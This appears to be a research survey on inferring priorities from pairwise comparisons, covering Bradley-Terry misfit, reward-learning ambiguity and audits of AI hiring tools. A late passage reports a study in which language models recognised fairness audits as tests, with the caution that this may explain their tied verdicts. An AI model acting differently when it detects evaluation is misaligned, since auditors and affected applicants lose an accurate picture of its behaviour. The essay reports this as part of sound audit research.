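Misfit therefore occurs only if the respondent combines gains in some other way. For example, suppose two goods go one after the other to a, b or c, and the respondent wants turns to pass from a to b, b to c, and c back to a. A rule scores 1 if the second good goes to the person whose turn is next, 0.5 if it goes to the person after that, and 0 if one person gets both goods. The best of the nine rules are ab, bc and ca.

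An auditor asks who should get the second good, without specifying who got the first.

| Second good to | Gain if a had the first | Gain if b had the first | Gain if c had the first | Lead by average | Lead by largest gain | Lead by middle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| c over b | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a over c | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

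Suppose the respondent goes by the largest gain. The largest gain from choosing b over a is 1, and the largest from choosing a over b is 0.5, so b leads by 0.5. With a β of about 2.2, the respondent prefers b to a, c to b and a to c, each in 75% of answers. A respondent who goes by the middle gain has the same cycle in reverse. One who averages the gains picks each option half the time in every comparison, and a score model fits those answers perfectly. All three respondents have the same priority and the same best rules.

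Pukdee and colleagues prove that choices fit Bradley-Terry exactly if and only if we can assign each output a positive number so that the odds of one output over another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds multiplied around any loop must then equal 1, but in the cycle they equal 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. When no exact fit exists, the fit converges to the nearest Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair by how often the auditor asks about it. If the auditor asks about the three pairs equally often, the nearest model gives all three people the same score, so it predicts 50% for every question, however much data there is, although the true figure is 75%.

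The choice of pairs can also determine which option ranks first. An auditor who omits the comparison between a and c finds that b beats a and c beats b, so c ranks first. Omitting the comparison between a and b instead puts a first, and omitting the one between b and c puts b first. The fit is perfect in all three cases, because two comparisons among three options form a tree.

A score model can fit badly even when the choices don't form a cycle. Suppose the respondent puts a weight of 0.2 on turn-taking and goes by the largest gain, with the other 0.8 on the usefulness of the second good, which is worth 1 to a, 0.5 to b and 0 to c. Then a leads b by 0.3, and b leads c by 0.3. In a score model a would lead c by 0.6, but the actual lead is 0.9. With a β of 3, a beats b in 71% of answers, and b beats c equally often. A score model that matches those rates predicts that a will beat c in 86%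 of answers, but the true figure is 94%.

Common tests for cycles would miss this. They often look for violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone scores imply this condition, and that most existing tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), the two models also imply a stronger condition, that in the same case a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The answers in the last example satisfy both conditions, but no Bradley-Terry model fits them.

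### What causes misfit

Every set of separable priorities has a matching score model, if the respondent adds the priorities up by weight and is never undecided. A cycle that persists in large samples therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, though not necessarily separability.

Noise is the first thing to rule out, because someone who likes three options equally, and answers one question about each pair at random, has a one in four chance of producing a cycle. In experiments on people, this has led to disputes over who is really intransitive. *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) objects that Kalenscher and colleagues identified intransitive participants with an index that was not based on a model of choice. It reclassifies the same participants using two criteria that allow a person's choices to vary.

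Indecision can look like intransitivity too. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested whether language models that judged pairs of texts kept their verdicts when the two texts swapped places. In most of the intransitive cases, a model could not consistently separate A from B, or B from C, but did separate A from C. Across the models, intransitivity correlated strongly (0.93) with how often a model reversed its verdict after the swap, and the reversals were mostly on close pairs. A judge with a single scale and a limited ability to see small differences would behave this way.

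A cycle can also come from how a respondent combines priorities, even when all of them are separable. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* described treatments by three attributes: the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained by survivors, and the number of days with migraine each week. It set the values so that anyone who always picks the treatment that is better on more attributes will choose in a cycle. Each attribute ranks the treatments consistently, and nothing depends on what happens in any other case. The cycle arises because this person counts the attributes on which each treatment is better instead of adding the attributes up by weight.

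The wording of a question can have a similar effect. If one question suggests that a has just received something and another suggests that c has, the respondent answers them against different backgrounds, and the leads need not add up. The pattern of misfit then reflects both an inseparable priority and the auditor's phrasing. Some cycles involve no priorities at all. Singh and Davidov found persistent cyclical structure in results from American professional basketball, where a team's style of play may suit it against some opponents and not others.

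*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that misfit in a language model can be more than noise. It examined the choices of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom an automated vehicle should spare. The choices violated the stronger transitivity condition in ways that random error around a single ranking could not explain. One check assumed no particular curve, logistic or otherwise, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of Bradley-Terry. The paper proposes that the model's choices reflect several rankings instead of one.

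An inseparable priority would also produce several rankings if the respondent pictured a different background each time. Suppose the respondent who wants turns to pass from a to b to c imagines, for each question, that one of the three people has received the first good, each equally often. If they imagine a, they rank b first, then c, then a. If they imagine b, the order is c, a, b, and if they imagine c, it is a, b, c. With no other noise, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in two thirds of answers. A respondent with no interest in turns who picked one of those three rankings at random for each question would give the same answers in the same proportions.

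## Which other ambiguities in comparison data change the best rule?

Comparison data never fully determine a respondent's priorities, but often this doesn't matter. Any ambiguity matters if two sets of scores that fit the answers equally well would lead a designer to different rules. This happened with inseparable priorities, where respondents who agreed on every question had different best rules.

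### Constants and multipliers

Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change which rule is best, and neither does adding a different constant to the scores in each case, as the earlier proof about refitted models showed. The constants don't matter in that proof because every rule is applied to every case, so they change every rule's total by the same amount.

Constants that differ by case stop being harmless when the system influences which cases arise. Suppose an assistant can answer a request at once or ask the user a question first. If it asks, a second case arises, in which it can give a long or a short answer. Respondents favour answering at once over asking by a lead of 2, and a long answer over a short one by a lead of 1. Two sets of scores that fit are:

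| Output | Scores A | Scores B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: answer at once | 2 | 2 |
| Case 1: ask first | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: long answer | 1 | 4 |
| Case 2: short answer | 0 | 3 |

Scores B are scores A with 3 added to both outputs in case 2. Local comparisons can't distinguish the two sets, because respondents never compare an output in one case with an output in the other. Under scores A, answering at once is best, with a total of 2 against 1 for asking and then giving the long answer, but under scores B, asking first is best, with 4 against 2.

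The same problem is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function assigns points to each step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the shortest route is best. If we add a constant 2 points to every step, each step earns 1 point and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Respondents who compare two equally long stretches of behaviour by total points give the same answers under both reward functions. In tasks of this kind, reward functions fitted in the usual way performed catastrophically badly unless the researchers added a fix. Many researchers give all episodes the same length, which makes the constant harmless because it changes every episode's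 total equally.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a general way to decide which ambiguities matter. It groups together reward functions that would produce the same data of a given kind, such as comparisons or demonstrations, so even unlimited data of that kind can't distinguish the members of a group. The data are good enough for a particular use, such as finding the best rule, if all the reward functions within each group give the same result.

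Potential shaping is a large ambiguity that passes this test. Suppose a courier can travel from start S to destination E either directly or through M.

| Step or route | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to M | 2 | 12 |
| M to E | 4 | −6 |
| S to E directly | 5 | 5 |
| Whole route through M | 6 | 6 |

The second column comes from giving each place a number, called its potential, which is 10 for M and 0 for S and E. Each step's reward then increases by the potential of the place the step enters and decreases by the potential of the place it leaves. (If later rewards count for less, the potential of the place entered is discounted at the same rate.) The route through M gains 10 on the way in and loses 10 on the way out, so its total stays at 6 and it still beats the direct route.

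Someone who compares only whole routes gives the same answers under both columns. Comparisons of single steps would distinguish the columns, because the direct step has a higher original reward than the step to M (5 against 2) but a lower shaped reward (5 against 12). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect potential shaping if all starting points have the same potential, while noisy comparisons of fragments can. The difference doesn't affect the choice of route, since shaping never changes which rules are best, but it matters to anyone who reads the rewards as a list of what the courier values, because the shaped column makes M look valuable in itself.

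Noise in the answers can help identify the best action. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a respondent who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the best action can't be determined from the answers.

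Now suppose the respondent follows Bradley-Terry with a β of 0.1. The respondent chooses the safe outcome over the loss in 73% of answers, and the win over the safe outcome in 75% if the win is worth 11 or 71% if it is worth 9. By comparing these percentages, the analyst can tell whether the win outweighs the loss, even without knowing β. This depends on the errors following the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the formula's exact form.

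An ambiguity can also be harmless in the environment where the analyst collected the data but harmful in another. Comparisons of possible behaviour don't determine the reward for impossible steps, which may become possible if the environment changes. Demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous, because an agent's choice of action depends only on the average reward over each action's possible results. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does the reverse. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues show that if the results of every action change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can make any policy look best.

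### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

In the assistant example, a respondent who favours answering at once may be judging only the next message, or the whole conversation likely to follow. The standard method in reinforcement learning assumes that people compare stretches of behaviour by the reward collected within them. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of the best available behaviour. They call this shortfall regret, but we call it segment regret here to distinguish it from the regret of a whole decision rule.

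Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal, so the best total it can get is −5. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal. It has collected −2 and can expect another −3, for a total of −5 and a segment regret of 0. In the other segment, it takes two steps away. It has also collected −2 but is now seven steps from the goal, so its total is −9 and its segment regret is 4. A respondent who judges by collected reward is indifferent between the two segments, but one who judges by segment regret, with a β of 1, picks the first 98% of the time.

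Knox and colleagues tested which description fits people better by teaching participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then asking them to compare short stretches of driving. After removing participants who did not seem to understand the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On set-aside answers, the average prediction error (log loss) was 0.62 for collected reward, 0.57 for segment regret and 0.69 for guessing. Those errors correspond to giving the observed answers probabilities of roughly 54%, 57% and 50%. Segment regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well, and the evidence comes from a single game.

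Segment regret is also an implausible explanation of how people answer some questions involving luck. If a risky bet was worth taking, its segment regret is zero whether it wins or loses, so under this model a respondent should prefer a lost bet to playing safe. Some people might prefer it if they think the question is about the quality of the decision, but others would surely prefer not to lose the money. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

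*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, examines what happens if people answer by segment regret but the analyst assumes they answer by collected reward. The fitted number for each step then estimates how far the step falls short of the best one available. For the courier, these numbers are 0 for S to M, 0 for M to E, and −1 for the direct step. They are a shaped version of the original rewards, with each place's potential equal to the most the courier can still earn from there. If the fit is exact, the analyst therefore still gets the right rule.

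A small error in the fitted numbers can undo this. Suppose there is also a road back from M to S, with a reward of −3 and a shortfall of 1. If every fitted number is 1 too high, going from S to M earns 1 and going back earns 0, so the courier gains a point on every round trip and never needs to arrive. Comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal such a shift. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the step with the highest fitted number at each place, instead of adding the numbers up as rewards. The courier then goes from S to M and from M to E, whatever constant is added to the numbers.

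They argue that developers of chat models have in effect been doing this already. Annotators judge one response at a time, and developers train the model as if the conversation ended there. Choosing the favoured response at each turn is reasonable if the annotators considered how the conversation would continue. If they considered only the response itself, the scores leave out its effect on later turns.

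### Goals and the way they are pursued

All of these methods assume some link between what respondents want and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the behaviour and must infer both.

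Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A simple version of this problem occurs in the Bradley-Terry model, where choice probabilities depend only on the product of the lead and β. Someone who wants a to get the good, with a lead of 0.5 and a β of 2.2, names a in 75% of answers. So does someone who wants b to get it, with a lead of −0.5 and a β of −2.2. The best rule is aa for the first person and bb for the second. Analysts rule out the second person by assuming that β is positive, so that people tend to choose what they prefer.

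Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help rule out the second person, however far-fetched that explanation may seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it. A program that describes them can therefore produce the behaviour with very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
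2. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum. One planner does what the person did whatever the reward, combined with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another explanation has the person maximising a reward for doing exactly what they did.
3. A sensible explanation has to say more, such as which of the person's choices were mistakes. It is therefore likely to be longer than the absurd ones.
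4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the sensible explanation takes only a few more symbols. The result is a person who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it.

More observations don't help, even in new environments, because each of these explanations can account for whatever the person does next. The behaviour alone excludes no reward function, and for any policy a designer picks, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

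The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the result that any reward function fits, because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Their claim is about reasonable languages, which have no settled definition. Still, choosing a language to favour sensible explanations would only be another way of adding the missing assumption.

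They conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation cannot supply. People seem to share many of these already, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. A chess player who gives away a queen and loses was probably trying to win, and few observers would seriously consider that the player was trying to lose. Relying on shared assumptions is a good answer for people but a weaker one for a language model, because the assumptions come from long experience of other people, and a model may make very different kinds of mistakes.

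An added assumption also has to be roughly true. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separates two problems. Several reward functions may fit even under the correct account of behaviour, and the account itself may be wrong. A stronger assumption leaves fewer reward functions that fit, but it is more likely to be false.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give an example of an ambiguity that a further assumption resolves. In their model, an AI system picks the option it likes best from a menu, but it may misread the menu. They first assume only that the AI's reading of a menu contains its reading of any smaller menu within it. Suppose the AI recommends the same article from every menu it receives. It may like that article best, or it may read every menu as containing only that article, in which case its recommendations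 reveal nothing about its preferences.

The additional assumption is that the AI's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only if the first menu contains the second. It follows that the AI reads each option as a single option and never reads two options as the same one. An analyst can then use the AI's choices from one-item menus to learn how it reads each option, and its choices from larger menus to learn what it prefers. The AI that always recommends the same article fails this condition, so an analyst can tell from the choices that the assumption is false. Kops and Tsakas still assume throughout that the AI picks the best option it sees and not the worst, and Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot justify this kind of assumption.

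### Answers from many people

Multiplying one person's benefits by a positive number doesn't change which option is best for that person, but it can change which option is best when a designer adds up benefits across people. Suppose 60 people gain 1 each from option A and nothing from B, and 40 people gain only from B. The total benefit from A is 60. The total from B is 40 if each of the 40 gains 1, and 400 if each gains 10. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, without error, A wins by 60 to 40 in both cases. A score model therefore gives A the same lead in both, about 0.41, even though B has the larger total benefit in the second.

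*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data used for the fit, such as who the respondent is, the day of the week, or the standard they were told to apply. One of its examples is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US financial aid for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on the users' comparisons, it will mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the minority who need the money.

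They prove that no method can always recover the order of the options by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. They also identify what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers instead. If the data cover all pairs equally, the fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. With two options this is just majority rule. With three, the fit can disagree with both the majority and the total benefit, as in this example:

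| Option | Benefit to each of 60 people | Benefit to each of 40 people | Total benefit | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 180 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 20% |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes and has the highest total benefit. But B beats C unanimously, so B has a higher average vote share than A and gets the highest fitted score. If the designer had left C out of the questionnaire, A would have come first, even though nobody prefers C to B. The 60 people could also have put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would have cut B's average to 40%. Borda counts are known for giving voters such incentives to misreport.

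Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fit does rank options by average benefit. Roughly, the hidden context has to cause the same pattern of variation for every option, independently of the other options. This condition plausibly holds if people agree about the options but judge them imprecisely. It fails for the Pell Grant information, because the value of that information varies far more between users than the value of most other content.

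The problem also appears in real training data. In a public dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, annotators judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward functions to these data and tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A reward function fitted to the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of the prompts. A reward function fitted to both halves together, without a record of which standard the annotators had used, did so on 25.1%.

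Their remedy is to fit a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single number. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the combination, so the method detected that something was missing. But it relies on an assumed form for the range. In the vote between A and B, it would receive the same 60 to 40 split whether B's supporters gain 1 or 10.

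A single respondent can also have hidden context. If a language model applies one standard in 60% of its answers and another in 40%, an auditor sees the same 60–40 split, but the counts don't show how much the choice matters under each standard.

Noisy answers help if people who care more also answer more consistently. With a β of 1 for everyone, A would get 55% of the votes if B's supporters gain 1 and 44% if they gain 10. But A would also get 55% in a second population, where 80 people gain 0.77 from A and 20 people gain 10 from B. B is better for this population, even though A is better for the first one, where B's supporters gain 1. Asking everyone the same question twice would separate the two, since about 35% of the first population and 37% of the second would answer A both times. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows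 that for any fixed number of repetitions, some pair of populations gives identical data and has opposite rankings.

Asking a person different questions can reveal more than repeating the same one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each option by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features, so that a person's benefit from an option is the weighted sum. The analyst can recruit as many people as necessary but can ask each of them very little. With one comparison per person, the analyst can work out the average weights, and therefore which option has the highest total benefit, but not how unequally an option's benefits are spread.

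Suppose people compare texts that are either formal or informal, and either long or short. In one population, half the people want formal text, half want informal text, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long text, half want short text, and nobody cares about formality. In both populations, any comparison that people care about splits them evenly. Yet a very formal text pleases half of the first population and annoys the other half, while the second population is indifferent to it. A designer who wants to avoid large inequalities needs to know which population will read the text.

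Two questions per person can distinguish these populations. Each person chooses first between a formal short text and an informal long one, then between a formal long text and an informal short one. Everyone in the first population picks formal both times or informal both times, while everyone in the second picks one of each. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, not just its average and spread. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person, and they note that developers typically don't keep that information when they collect comparison data.

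One question per person can also be enough if it asks whether the person strongly prefers one option. Half the people in the first population strongly prefer the formal text to an equally long informal one, while nobody in the second population does. The question works only if everyone means the same thing by "strongly".

The proofs also require that the analyst can construct a question about any combination of features, which may be difficult with real texts. Two questions suffice here, when no number of repetitions did before, because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights can be scaled to the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anyone else about the options as a whole. The result can show that a population disagrees about formality but not about length. Because the scaling removes differences in how much people care overall, the result cannot show that those who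 prefer informal text have ten times as much to gain.

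## When does this ambiguity matter for auditing an AI system?

People audit AI systems to describe what a system does now, to predict what it will do under new conditions (such as when it has a memory or handles many cases at once), or to infer its priorities and build them into another system. An auditor who only wants a description often doesn't need to infer priorities, so it doesn't matter that several sets of them fit the system's answers.

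### Describing what a system does

Suppose a system allocates the two goods from the earlier examples and considers each in a separate request that doesn't mention the other. If the auditor asks the same questions in the same format, and the answers match the decisions the system makes in use, then the answers give the decision rule. If the system always names a, the rule is aa and b gets nothing, whether the system favours a or aims for shares of 0.6 and 0.4 but fails to reach them.

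A system that answers partly at random also follows a rule, but a probabilistic one. If it names a in 75% of answers to each question, independently, then a gets both goods 56% of the time, each person gets one 38% of the time, and b gets both 6% of the time. An auditor who cares about even sharing can judge these figures without knowing whether even sharing is one of the system's priorities, because the standard comes from the auditor or the law.

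A system can meet a target share without tracking its past choices if it chooses at random. If it names a with 60% probability in each separate answer, a will get about 600 of 1,000 goods, which meets a target of 0.6. Language models may seldom do this. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested several prominent models on kidney-allocation scenarios and found that they usually made deterministic choices, even when they had the option of flipping a coin.

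An auditor can't ask a large system about every case, but a random sample of the cases it handles is enough to estimate a rate. If the true selection rate is 30%, an estimate from 1,000 sampled decisions will usually be within 3 percentage points of it.

New York City's hiring law works this way. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), requires the audit to calculate the tool's selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity category. The auditor then compares the rates to get an impact ratio, as the law blog Byte Back explains. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. With invented numbers:

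| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 250 | 60 | 24% | 0.80 |

The published results must also include the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The calculation does not include the tool's preferences.

Some effects across employers don't appear in any one employer's figures. Suppose ten firms each reject 60% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the firms' decisions are independent, 0.6% of applicants are rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same model and it gives each applicant the same result every time, 60% are rejected everywhere, although each firm's selection rate is unchanged. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this proportion, called the systemic exclusion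 rate, in simulated labour markets where firms share a model or choose different ones. An auditor can measure it without inferring any priority, but only with records that link each applicant's results across firms.

### When the audit's answers are not the system's decisions

All of this depends on the system's answers in the audit matching its decisions in use, but a difference in format alone can make them diverge. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight language models judge 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100, pairs and lists of four. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. But the same model shortlisted both versions every time when asked for a yes-or-no decision. An auditor who saw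 only those decisions would conclude that the missing qualifications didn't matter, despite their effect on the scores.

A cutoff can turn scores into decisions, but the cutoff that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. Even the best cutoff reproduced them imperfectly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on shortlisted and on rejected résumés) between 78% and 99%. So if an employer uses scores with a cutoff, the auditor has to count the decisions that cutoff produces.

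Pairwise questions add another difficulty because the model may respond to the order of the options. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that these two were more likely to pick the weaker résumé in that case, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also call a tie.

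*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models, acknowledges that head-to-head comparisons may not reflect hiring workflows that evaluate each candidate independently. If the deployed tool never compares two candidates, a pairwise audit does not directly measure its decisions, and the auditor needs a theory, such as a score model, to infer those decisions from the audit results.

A model may also treat an obvious test differently from ordinary work. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed five models sets of four applications that were identical except for the applicants' names, then asked them in a separate session what the request was for. In their own words, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models had also declared a tie in all of these comparisons. When the applications differed in quality as well, the models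 volunteered this explanation 2% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran can't say whether recognizing the test caused the ties, because the applications that looked like a test were also equal in quality.

### Predicting what a system will do

The impact ratio of 0.80 could come from two different tools. One advances anyone with five years' experience, which 30% of the men and 24% of the women have. The other ignores experience and marks women down. If next year's women applicants have as much experience as the men, the first tool's ratio will rise to 1.00 and the second's will stay at 0.80. This year's ratio is correct for both tools, but an auditor can't predict next year's from it alone.

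The auditor can settle this by asking more questions about single cases. The auditor can submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name, and only the second tool will treat them differently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a paired-résumé method to study racial bias in 14 models, with 24,024 paired postings per model. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models, so a finding about one generation doesn't reliably predict the bias of the next.

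Paired résumés measure the effect of a name, but the impact ratio also depends on who applies. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) instead scored about 10,000 real candidate–job pairs, one at a time, after removing names and other personal details. Any gap between groups in such data has to come from the rest of the résumé. (The study compares language models with its authors' own product, which gives them an interest in the result.)

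An auditor who asks only about single cases can't tell what a system will do when it starts to consider cases together. For example, the system that gives each good to a when asked separately could be prioritizing either benefit to a or proportionality with target shares of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, since both were shown earlier to produce the same answers. If the system has to allocate both goods in one decision, it will give both to a under the first priority and one to each person under the second.

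The difference between the two forecasts depends on how the system receives its cases. The table assumes that the goods are equal and that a proportional system gets as close to its target as it can, either within each batch or over everything it remembers.

| How the system decides | a's share under benefit to a | a's share under proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| One good at a time, no memory | 100% | 100% |
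| Two goods at once | 100% | 50% |
| Three goods at once | 100% | 67% |
| Four goods at once | 100% | 50% |
| Five goods at once | 100% | 60% |
| One good at a time, with memory | 100% | 60% in the long run |

With memory, the proportional system gives the first five goods to a, b, a, b and a. An engineer who adds a memory, or who sends requests in groups to save money, may not think of this as a change to the system's priorities. The priorities do stay the same, but under proportionality the change reduces a's share from everything to about half. An audit of the old version would not have revealed this effect.

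Wider authority, by contrast, need not change how the system decides. If a city puts the same system in charge of ten times as many goods and it still considers each one alone, *a* receives ten times as much, and the auditor can count again. The two priorities lead to different forecasts only if the wider role also gives the system new information, such as a record of what other offices have handed out. If the record shows that *a* received eight of the last ten goods, a proportional system will give the next one to *b*, while a system that favours *a* will ignore the record.

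An auditor who can run the new version before launch, with realistic batches and histories, can count its decisions instead of forecasting them. The auditor has to infer the model's priorities when the new conditions don't exist yet or are too varied to test.

### Copying priorities into another system

A developer who wants a second system to behave like the first can train it on the first system's answers until it gives the same ones. If the second system also decides each case separately, this copies the first system's rule, and it makes no difference which priority was behind the rule.

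Copying the inferred priorities is riskier, because the new system may use them in decisions the old one never made. A planner that uses the fitted scores to allocate both goods at once gives both to person a. If the first system was prioritizing proportionality, it would have given each person one good instead. The copy would still pass the original audit, since the two systems give the same answer to every separate question.

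Even if an auditor correctly infers the first system's priorities, they may not be worth copying. A designer who surveys people wants to satisfy their priorities, but an auditor has no duty to satisfy an AI model's priorities.

### Does a language model imagine the other cases?

In Flanigan and Si's account, which they built for human respondents, a respondent considers what the system might do in all the other cases. They say their results are relevant whenever researchers use pairwise comparisons as evidence about human values, including in the alignment of language models. In that setting, people judge the model's responses, so the claim doesn't cover an audit in which the model itself chooses. They also give no evidence that a model asked about good 1 represents possible recipients of good 2.

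It isn't clear that people do this either. Economists distinguish narrow bracketing (making each decision as if it were the only one) from broad bracketing (considering decisions together). *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 67–78% of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers and only 3–28% as broad bracketers, depending on the experiment. Some people also seem to bracket differently in different situations.

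A narrow bracketer with a target share of 0.6 for recipient *a* would treat good 1 as the only good. Giving *a* everything is closer to the target than giving *a* nothing, so the bracketer would choose *a*, and would do the same for good 2. Flanigan and Si's averaging respondent gives the same answers, but the narrow bracketer reaches them without considering other cases. The two respondents differ when they see both goods at once, because a narrow bracketer may still decide each good separately and give both to *a*.

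The auditor's problem therefore doesn't depend on the model imagining anything. A language model's answer depends on the text it receives, and in an audit of separate cases, each prompt leaves out the other cases. The same audit results are consistent with many different behaviours on prompts that include those cases. Flanigan and Si's account would let the auditor predict how a model with a given priority will answer a separate question, but nobody has shown that these predictions hold for a model.

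*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) shows that if a person's preferences are additive and don't depend on context, they always make the same choices whether they consider decisions separately (narrow bracketing) or together (broad bracketing). Separable priorities are additive in this sense, so comparing a model's separate and joint decisions could help test for them. If the model gives recipient *a* both goods when it allocates them separately but splits them when it allocates them together, it isn't following a fixed separable priority. If it gives *a* both goods either way, it may favour *a*, or it may have a target and apply it to one good at a time. A split doesn't prove that the model has a target either, since it might match two goods to two names out of habit.

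### Joint and separate decisions by AI models

No published study appears to test for a priority on shares by giving a language model the same goods separately and together. Several studies have varied how many candidates a model sees at once.

Vohra and Ravikiran's study is the closest. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants together. An earlier study by Lukk (2026) reported that models favoured minority applicants when they rated charitable aid requests singly but penalized some of them when they ranked the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

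This is reasonably strong evidence about one possible difference between formats. The hiring data rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the charitable-aid study, but the lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule one out. The models could also declare ties, whereas the earlier audits required a strict order, and that requirement may have caused part of the original reversal.

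The study doesn't test whether a model prioritizes giving each group a set share of loans. The ratings and yes-or-no decisions concerned one application at a time, and the rankings ordered four applicants by priority, without a running total or several places to fill. A model with that priority would have had no way to apply it. Vohra and Ravikiran advise treating approval under one format as applying only to that format.

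*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) has a similar limitation. It had a model score freelancers individually, then repeated the analysis with rankings of three profiles to check whether the model's decision logic shifted. The three freelancers competed for a single project, so no choice depended on who had won another project.

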